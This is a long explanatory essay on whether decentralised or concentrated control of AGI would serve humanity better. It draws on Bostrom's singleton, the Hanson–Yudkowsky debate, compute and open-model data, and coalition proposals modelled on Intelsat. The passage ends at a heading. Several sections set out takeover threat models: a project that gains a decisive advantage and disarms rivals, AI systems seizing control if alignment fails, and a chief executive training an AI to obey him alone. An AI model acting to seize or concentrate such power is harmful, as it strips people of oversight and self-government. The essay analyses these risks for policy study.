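# Would decentralised AGI help or hurt after AGI arrives? How to compare the outcomes

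## The question, its terms and the main answers given so far

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a set of systems, that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Decentralised AGI is an arrangement in which no person, firm, state or AI system can decide alone how the most capable systems are used. Philosophers, economists and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether this would leave humanity better or worse off than control by one party or a few. Their disagreement covers the period from the first months after AGI exists to the far future, so an arrangement that works for five years and then breaks down does not count as a success.

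A sports club faces this trade-off when it decides who can access its bank account. If only the treasurer has access, the club has just one person to vet and one password to protect, but nobody else can notice when money goes missing. If ten members have full access, one of them is more likely to be careless or dishonest, but the other nine can check the statement and ring the bank. Suppose the account holds €10,000 and each person with access has a 1 per cent chance per year of abusing it. A lone treasurer can take everything, so the expected loss is €100 a year. With ten members, abuse is about ten times as likely. If the others stop the thief after €500, the expected loss is about €50 a year; if they notice only after €2,000, it is about €200. To compare the two arrangements, the club therefore needs to know how much damage one person can do before the others react, as well as how many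 people have access. The club could instead require two signatures on every payment. That would stop a lone thief, but a dispute between the two signatories would also block legitimate payments such as the electricity bill.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. The frontier is the most capable set of AI systems at a given time. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in a 1965 paper that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would design the next. This rapid, self-reinforcing progress is called an intelligence explosion. If it happened inside one project, a modest lead over the next developer could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate all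 rivals.

A unipolar world has one centre of decisive power, and a multipolar world has several or many. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI, treats the two as ends of a wide spectrum, with a handful of national AI projects somewhere in between.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the intended goals, but a full definition must also specify whose intentions count. A developer, a government and a user may all want different things from the same model. A world with many systems that serve owners in conflict with each other also differs from a world with one system that serves a single owner.

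An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once other people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer's access.

### Bostrom's singleton

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the debate its term for the unipolar extreme, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

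The concept of a singleton is much wider than world government. A world dictatorship qualifies, and so does a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight. Bostrom also counts cases without any ruler, such as all advanced cultures coming to hold the same values, or a moral code spreading because its followers favour one another until there is no longer any advantage in holding out. A reader commenting under *Singletons Rule OK*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, objected that the world is already a singleton on so broad a definition. The objection has some force. The broad definition also means that "singleton" and "decentralised" are not strict opposites, since a world bound by a shared code could be both. The hard cases to compare are the narrower ones, where one government, one group or one AI has the final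 say.

In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off. His examples are arms races, a race to colonise space that burns up the resources the settlers went for, and evolutionary competition that drifts towards a future nobody would want. He adds the case of a state or clique that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. This is a slightly odd argument for a singleton, because the winner might well become one, but his point is that a singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly than one that a victor imposes.

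But Bostrom also objected that a singleton would make everyone's future depend on one regime. When a state goes bad today, other states can overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, foreign technology can spread into it, and the example of better-run neighbours can encourage reform. A bad singleton would have no outside societies to correct it in these ways. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within its borders, but a bad singleton, where people would most need that variety, is less likely to allow it. Creating a singleton could also do serious harm, especially if one nation tried to do it by force against powerful rivals. He noted that trying to prevent one could do serious harm too.

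Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance and AI that might help a singleton form, though he thought cryptography might hinder it. The historical trend is weak support because it has produced larger units but not yet a single one at the top. His further claim that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security might be stable for ever matters more for the long run.

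### Whether one system would pull ahead

One of Bostrom's routes to a singleton was a breakthrough in AI by one party. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky argued for several years about how plausible that route is. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" refers to an AI improving itself very fast. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson recorded the motion for the live debate, which was that first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion.

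Yudkowsky pictured a small team that combines published research with a few insights of its own and builds an AI able to rewrite itself. Each improvement then helps the AI make the next, and the rest of the world falls behind. Hanson replied that the gains from major advances had become more widely shared over history. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about equally by farmers taking over territory and by neighbours copying them. The regions that industrialised first gained a good deal but still needed a larger economy around them. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, and added that good tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse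 and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding. Hanson granted that Yudkowsky might be right and thought somebody should work on the possibility.

Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on the terrain of technology, and he described three kinds. On smooth terrain, nobody takes everything, even if nobody shares. On steeper terrain, the outcome depends on sharing, because participants who share stay roughly level while one who hoards can pull ahead as its gains compound. On terrain with cliffs, where he placed AI, a single discovery immediately gives one participant the option of taking over the world, however much everyone shared before.

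Neither man has clearly won. Yudkowsky observed in 2011 that AI projects made little use of one another's work, but that no longer holds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026 that competitors copy and absorb innovations within months. But he also conceded the other side's central worry, that a self-improving system could outweigh everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's computing power if it learned to get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt.

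The speed of progress also affects how many people have a say. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a later dispute between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that gradual progress would leave time to test weaker systems and involve governments. It adds that there would be no real point of control, because ordinary, messy political and economic competition would decide most of the outcome.

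Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed over whether a singleton would be welcome, though by less than their tone suggested. Yudkowsky found the alternative abhorrent. Many powers, each physically able to attack any other, would devote their resources to defence and deterrence, and nobody could stop an owner of vast computing power from tormenting the minds inside it. He would have accepted stable global rules in place of a single ruler, for instance a constitutional system under majority control. Hanson feared the contest for control, since a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes that it does. In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK* he conceded that people might want a singleton if they could choose the sort, but said that he was wary of the war it might take to create one. Another commenter argued there that uncertainty about morality favours a singleton, because a singleton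 can dissolve itself, while a wave of space settlers cannot be called back. Bostrom's point about permanent stability suggests, however, that a singleton unwilling to dissolve itself would never have to.

### Open models and the argument of 2026

For a long time, the people debating this question were readers of the same few blogs. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, made it a matter of company strategy and national policy. Supporters of open release want AI capability to spread beyond a few laboratories and many more people to look for faults. Opponents worry that it also helps anyone who wants to attack computer networks or build a biological weapon.

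In April 2026 Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, debated Guillaume Verdon, the head of the computing company Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. The venture capital firm a16z published the exchange as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). In July the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, compared today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s in *All Watched Over* (2026). Personal computers ended the mainframe's dominance because machines got smaller and cheaper. AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, so Barak feared that concentrated power could be the default. He wanted nobody, including the AI itself, to have a monopoly on intelligence. Zuckerberg's essay followed in August.

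The main answers differ in what they recommend and in how confidently they are held. Bostrom holds that a good type of singleton could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson judge that merging western AGI development into one project is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. Zuckerberg thinks the widest distribution is the safest because people with competing interests check one another, though his company plans to supply the product. Ben Goertzel, who founded the decentralised AI network SingularityNET, also favours wide distribution. Buterin is more worried and, as Bitcoinist reported in January 2025, wants to speed up protective technologies in a decentralised and democratic way, with liability rules and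 regulation as safeguards. Duettmann makes the most modest claim, that multipolar futures have been studied too little to be dismissed.

### Building AGI and controlling it

Some of the apparent conflict between these answers comes from confusing how many projects should build AGI with how widely control should be spread once it exists. Whether few or many projects build AGI, control could afterwards be either concentrated or widely spread.

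| | Control ends up in few hands | Control ends up in many hands |
|---|---|---|
| **One project builds AGI** | The project, or the government behind it, keeps the best systems for itself | Binding rules limit the project, and many firms adapt its models and sell access |
| **Several projects build AGI** | One pulls ahead decisively, or a state takes them all over | Rivals stay close together and sell or release what they build |

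The number of builders still affects the odds of a decentralised outcome. Forethought considers the top right-hand case, in which a single project opens its models to others, in some detail and finds it fragile. The single project would share access as a matter of policy, whereas competing projects do so to survive, and a policy is easier to reverse. *All Watched Over* ends with a similar warning that centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future, though its support for this is an analogy with revolutions that turned authoritarian. Starting with several projects doesn't guarantee a decentralised outcome either, if Yudkowsky was right about cliffs.

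The comparison therefore concerns control after AGI, and the number of projects enters as part of the starting position. It has to establish whether an arrangement would last before crediting it with any long-run benefit, which gives the following order:

1. Say what many hands would hold, whether models, hardware or the right to decide, and find a way to measure it.
2. Choose the scenarios to compare.
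3. Test whether control would stay distributed in each of them.
4. Estimate the risks in each: AI systems taking control, a small group of people seizing power, misuse by many actors or war between a few, and the slow loss of human influence and values under long competition.
5. Value the futures that survive those risks.
6. Work out what a decentralised ecosystem would do after AGI, and what it would need in order to work.
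7. Combine the estimates into an overall judgement.

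## What exactly is distributed, and how to measure it

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to read scans. One company trained the model and can change its instructions overnight, another owns the chips it runs on, and the two share the hospital's fee. The hospital has only access. If ten thousand other hospitals sign up, access becomes much more widely distributed, but the same two companies still control the model and the chips and collect the fees.

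"Control of AGI" covers at least six things, and different parties can hold each of them.

| Layer | What a holder can do | How to measure its spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Supply computing capacity or cut it off | Effective number of owners |
| Ability to train frontier models | Build the next generation | Effective number of developers, and the leader's lead in months |
| Possession of weights | Copy, run and alter a model without asking | Lead of closed models over open ones |
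| Authority over instructions and values | Decide what the model aims at, whom it obeys and what it refuses | Number of parties whose consent a change needs |
| Access | Use the model | Number of users, and how many parties can shut them out |
| Income | Receive the profits | Effective number of owners |

### Three ways of counting

The effective number of holders is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Suppose five companies own 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the world's AI chips (invented figures). The squared shares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.275, and 1 divided by 0.275 is about 3.6. Ownership is then about as concentrated as it would be among 3.6 equal companies. If the two largest merged, four companies would remain, but the effective number would drop to about 2.1.

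This number can mislead when shares carry votes. If one company holds 51 per cent and seven others hold 7 per cent each, the effective number is still 3.4, but the largest company wins every majority vote. So it also helps to count the parties in the smallest group that can push a given decision through. For AGI to be decentralised, that count must be at least two. In the sports club, it was one when ten members each had full access, and two when every payment needed two signatures. A blockchain organisation with thousands of voters can have a count of two or three if a few members hold most of the votes.

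The value of a lead measured in time depends on how fast the field is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of task they can complete, using data from the testing organisation METR. It gives a lag of about 4.4 months for open models and a task-length doubling time of 5.5 months for closed ones, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If AI that does AI research cut the doubling time to one month, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long. That last figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a lead that looks harmless today might not stay harmless in an intelligence explosion.

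### Chips and power

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, measures computing power by converting different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about a quarter and all Chinese companies together at just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

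Meta had roughly 10 per cent, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together had about 36 per cent. If those three had equal shares and the remaining 29 per cent belonged to many small owners, the effective number of owners would be between eight and nine. An uneven split among the three would lower it somewhat. Ownership is therefore spread fairly widely by the standards of heavy industry, and no single site dominates either. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, one of the largest, held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, out of some 20 million sold worldwide.

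But many developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's rough guesses for each developer imply an effective number of just over four within the group, though the figures for Google's and Meta's divisions are very uncertain.

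Both patterns could change quickly. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. This extrapolates from one or two good years, and money limits how long such growth can last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1 per cent of world output. Still, the direction is plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 figure.

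Renting also makes rivals depend on one another. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google supplies Anthropic with chips while developing models that compete with Anthropic's. Counting developers separately overstates their independence if two of them would have to stop work when a third declined to renew a lease.

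### The lead at the frontier

The company with the most capable AI model changes often. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Based on these scores and the models' release dates, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI retook it in December, Google regained it in February 2026, and OpenAI did so in March. Four changes in four months are good evidence that no company is pulling far ahead. But all four were between the same two companies, and the margins were mostly smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The index also includes only models that Epoch AI could score, so a company that keeps its best system for internal use could have a longer lead than the index shows.

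The usual measure for open-weight models is a lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb, a programmer who publishes lag charts, defines it as the open model's release date minus the date when a closed model first reached the same score. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had meanwhile reached 60, so GLM-5.2 was still nine points behind, a gap the lag doesn't measure. The lag is also shortest on release day and grows by a day each day until the next open model appears.

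According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a line through open models' lags on one popular index and found that it reached zero on 3 December, the day Raschka's chart later appeared. He didn't believe the forecast himself, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Anyone who claims that open models are about to catch up should have to show it on more than one index.

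Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, the private tests are biased against open models, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

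The lag varies by skill, too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. That caution gained some support when AISI and its American counterpart tested the newer Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the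 lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

Chinese laboratories have led in open weights for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS in *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, even though Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI chips. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 about six months later, with roughly a tenth of the estimated training computation (the figure for GPT-5 is speculative). A small share of the chips is therefore compatible with a short lag, but these figures don't show that it is compatible with ever taking the overall lead.

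### Wide access is not wide control

A company could give a personal AI agent to a billion people while training the underlying model and running it in its own data centres. Measured by number of users, the technology would be very widely distributed, but the company alone would have authority over the model's instructions and values, and could change how every agent behaves without asking anybody. Zuckerberg's plan for personal agents makes it easy to confuse widespread use with distributed control.

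Brendan Luyt, who teaches information studies at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, made a similar objection in August 2026. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he questioned the assumption that "everyone" is a population to whom a company can simply supply access. He recalled that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries as a matter of rights, and that the main beneficiary was Facebook. The precedent shows a company widening access and increasing its own power with the same product, though it doesn't prove that AI agents will have the same effect.

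A developer can use its authority without users noticing. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade some answers when a customer appeared to be using its model to train a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may work with the best systems and on what. There is a case for such restrictions, and Konwinski accepts that powerful models could help people build weapons. But a measure of control should count a company's ability to change answers without users being able to tell, whatever its motive.

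To see who has authority, it is more useful to ask about particular decisions than to count customers:

- Who can change the model's instructions or retrain it, and does anyone else have to agree?
- Can the user see that a change has happened?
- Can the user keep the old version, or move their data and habits to a competitor within a few days?

Users who can switch easily between several suppliers have some influence, even though each supplier controls its own model. But switching doesn't help them avoid a restriction that all the good suppliers impose.

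People can also receive income from AGI without having authority over it. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and part of that money goes to the companies that rent it chips and through them to their shareholders. A firm with two classes of shares can pay dividends to millions of people while its founder keeps most of the votes. Those shareholders would share in the wealth that AGI creates without having a say in what the AGI does.

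### Open weights are not independence

Once someone downloads a model, the developer no longer controls that copy, and the holder can retrain it or remove its safeguards. But the holder still needs computing power to run it.

The open-weight model DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, while a top consumer graphics card holds about 32. A user would need at least 21 such cards just to load the model, so most people would use a hosting company, which will often rent from a large cloud firm. The supply of hardware is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. A government could not recall an open model's weights, but it could try to stop the model from running at scale by putting pressure on a few companies.

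Smaller models give users more independence but are less capable. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, runs without an internet connection on a PC with one consumer graphics card, as Sunnetci (2026) reported for the news agency Anadolu. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for such hardware matched frontier performance within a year. The lag therefore depends on the hardware a user can access. Someone who can pay for space in a data centre is about four months behind the best closed models, while someone who relies on a single graphics card may be up to a year behind.

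Holders of open weights also depend on the laboratories for the next version. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Holders can adapt these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. If the few companies that release strong open models stopped doing so, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind newer models each month.

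### Training over the internet

Some developers hope to escape this dependence by pooling chips that belong to thousands of people. This is easy to confuse with the largest companies' plans to spread a training run across many sites, which would leave control with one developer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run of this kind that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for regulation, distinguishes such runs from community projects in which many owners contribute chips over the internet.

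Slow communication is the difficulty for a community project. During training, each group of chips processes a batch of data, calculates how the model's parameters should change and shares the result with all the others before starting the next batch. This exchange is quick inside a data centre, but a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about eight days. The full training run would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

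Researchers have found several ways to cut the traffic. With a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before exchanging results, which cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500. Participants can also round the numbers they send from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the largest changes. They can transmit one part of the model while they are still computing another. The company Pluralis instead splits the model itself, so a home computer needs to hold only a few layers. Larger models suit this approach better, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so participants spend proportionally less time waiting.

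Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well, is easier to spread across many machines. Volunteers' machines can generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a central group of machines updates the model itself. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, using more than 800 contributing machines.

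These methods somewhat reduce the quality of the trained model. Going from one participant to eight under DiLoCo lowers quality as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times the computation of a centralised one to reach the same quality, though nobody has tested this at anything like that scale.

As of December 2025, the largest completed runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, around a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimated for the largest frontier models. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, against five-fold at the frontier. If both rates held, community runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can, because the projects would run out of contributors first. It compares them with two earlier efforts:

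- Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, could at its peak rate have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is similar to GPT-4.
- Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre able to manage about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier run in 2025.

Epoch AI concludes from these two comparisons that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The range is wide because Folding@home relied on volunteers, whereas Bitcoin pays its miners. No training network has yet shown that it can pay contributors on Bitcoin's scale. Even the lower figure may be generous, because Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found, already ran at more than a third of Folding@home's peak speed, so matching that peak would less than triple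 its size.

Even if a community project reached the frontier, its contributors might not control the model. Someone has to choose the training data, set the objective and decide who receives the finished weights. If a company makes those choices, a person who lends a graphics card has no say in them. To give contributors some control, the project's rules would have to grant them a vote on those choices, or at least a copy of the weights.

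## Which scenarios to compare

A training network that gives every contributor a vote is one way to control AGI, and a laboratory that answers to one president is another. Nobody can compare every arrangement in between. The comparison needs a short list, and whoever draws it up can easily settle the result in advance by leaving out the other side's best case. Four questions help to avoid this:

- How many centres hold frontier systems: one, a few or many?
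- Who are they: firms, states, a coalition of states, individuals or AI systems?
- Does alignment with the controllers' goals succeed?
- Can anyone enforce common rules on all the centres?

The possible answers make 60 combinations (3 × 5 × 2 × 2). Many make little sense, such as a single centre made up of millions of individuals, and others hardly differ from each other. The six scenarios below cover the main differences. Alignment can succeed or fail in all of them, so an analyst should work through each one twice, once with each result. Any of the six could turn into control by AI systems if alignment failed, so that outcome is not listed as a separate scenario.

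| Scenario | Who decides | How it could arise | What would keep it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | One government | A state takes over or directs its leading laboratories | Its hold on chips, and its armed forces |
| A coalition of states | Member governments, by vote | Allies sign a treaty | Each member's power to block or switch off the project |
| One private firm | The chief executive, the board or the largest shareholders | One laboratory pulls ahead | Its lead, and its government's consent |
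| A few rival firms or states | Each rival separately | Today's competition continues | Similar strength, so that none can dominate the rest |
| Wide distribution under enforced rules | Each holder, within common limits | Strong open models spread, and states agree on limits | Monitoring, penalties and defences against attack |
| Wide distribution without enforced rules | Each holder alone | Strong open models spread, and nobody agrees on limits | Cheap defence, and gains from trade |

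The last three scenarios count as decentralised AGI. The national project and the single firm do not, and a coalition counts only if no member can outvote all the others.

### A good and a bad version of each

A scenario's name reveals little about how people would live in it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, deals with this by writing two endings for each of the five scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures*. The scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. In one of them, The Plateau, progress slows and smaller, cheaper models run locally by 2027. It ends in either "A Bright Winter", with resilience, trust and wide access, or "Decentralised Mayhem".

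The six scenarios here need the same treatment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States could create a national project without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and facilities and compel firms to accept defence contracts. If the government used these powers to claim enough computing capacity, it would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere, though lawyers dispute whether it could do so without Congress or the courts. In the good version, Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse a new training run, and staff can trigger an emergency pause. The project also plans from the start how to use a decisive lead without violence or taking away its adversaries' sovereignty, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that this last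 part may be impossible. In the bad version, the government skips these safeguards, and either a few officials use the system against their own country or a frightened rival attacks first.

A coalition goes well if its members check one another and share the benefits with outsiders. It goes badly if the largest member seizes the data centres once AGI exists, or if the members agree so closely that they become a permanent club of rich countries.

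A single private firm would probably not stay in charge for long, because its government could step in. A government that intervened late would be running a national project that nobody had planned. At best, the firm has shareholders in many countries, sells access widely and obeys a regulator that can enforce its decisions. At worst, the chief executive has the system trained to obey him personally and then ignores the board.

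Rivalry between a few firms or states is the scenario closest to the present. If it goes well, customers can switch supplier and the rivals agree on limits that each can verify. If it goes badly, each rival cuts safety testing for fear of falling behind, or a crisis between two states becomes a war.

If AGI is widely distributed under enforced rules, an enforcer strong enough to stop every holder of a frontier model could become a singleton itself. The good version of this scenario requires several independent bodies to agree before any of them can act, and limits the rules to catastrophic uses such as biological weapons. In the bad version, the enforcer watches everyone, or nobody enforces the rules. Without enforcement, people have to rely on having defences such as vaccines and secure software ready before attacks happen. If the defences come too late, one attacker among millions could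 cause a catastrophe.

### Why the first project might govern the world

The coalition has the most detailed plan of the six, and the case for it starts from a worry about any single project. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. If alignment is achievable, somebody has to choose the system's goals, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve later changes. The board would then control the AGI and its successors. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, superintelligence would give the project a decisive strategic advantage unless others acted quickly. The project might automate over 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and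 stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could force it to give power away, though it could choose to, for instance by releasing its models.

MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative. They also say that the outcome depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the intelligence explosion is, and that nobody knows this yet.

Whether the project becomes a world government also depends on who runs it. A private firm is the least likely to become one, since its own government starts with far more force. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to restrain, because it would have more force, fewer adversaries outside it and possibly the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar still favour a coalition. Their choice gives up some outside checks in return for internal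 ones, so it relies heavily on the coalition's own rules.

They prefer governments to firms because nobody designed corporate boards to hold political power, and prefer several governments to one because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. They give three reasons for admitting only democracies to the governing group:

- The US is unlikely to hand so much power to a global body, and pressing it to do so might lead it to go alone.
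- Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.
- In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

The second argument is weaker than it looks. Counting in orders of magnitude makes sense if the people left out hold much the same range of moral views as those represented, but a coalition of rich democracies would leave out whole religious and political traditions.

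The arrangement would be temporary, because designing a permanent world government is very hard and people could do it better later with AGI's help. Each country's votes would be fixed in advance so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The votes would also be weighted, because if every country had one vote, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that fixed weights could become very disproportionate as populations change.

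They claim only that the prospect of a world government makes these features more desirable. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further and tentatively calls a coalition the most desirable feasible option. This is in tension with Hadshar and Davidson's 2024 judgement that merging western projects would probably be bad. The two judgements differ partly because they use different comparisons. A coalition adds checks on power compared with a US-only project but removes some compared with well-regulated private competition, as Forethought acknowledges. A forum summary of an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, likewise presents the coalition mainly as safer than a US-only project, and not necessarily as the ideal.

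### The Intelsat precedent

The proposed coalition borrows much of its structure from Intelsat, the organisation that built the global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the US had the technology and money to build the network alone in the early 1960s. It chose to share because it wanted influence in developing countries during the Cold War. It also needed some consent from other countries, since the system required ground stations abroad.

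In 1964 the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the US 60.1 per cent, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen types of important decision needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them for ever.

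Intelsat, the satellite network, is a case of a dominant country giving up its majority more or less as agreed. The US promised to renegotiate in return for quick and favourable terms. The satellites covered every continent by 1969, talks began that year, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US share at 40 per cent and transferred management from the American company COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small, and Intelsat's members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

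But a majority in Intelsat never gave the US the means to ignore its partners. Forethought replies that the US depends on allies even more for AGI than it did for satellites. That may be true while the US is building AGI. Once a country has AGI in its own data centres, it might learn to make the equipment it used to import, and it would then have no reason to renegotiate. Forethought's draft treaty sets the deadline for permanent arrangements at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. If an intelligence explosion took one year, the interim rules could govern all of it.

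Forethought tries to guard against this. The US would have 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most matters alone. The most important decisions, on the AI's goals, the release of weights and deployment, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founding members. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. These physical controls matter more than the voting shares, because they might still work if the US stopped honouring the treaty.

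### What excluded states could object to

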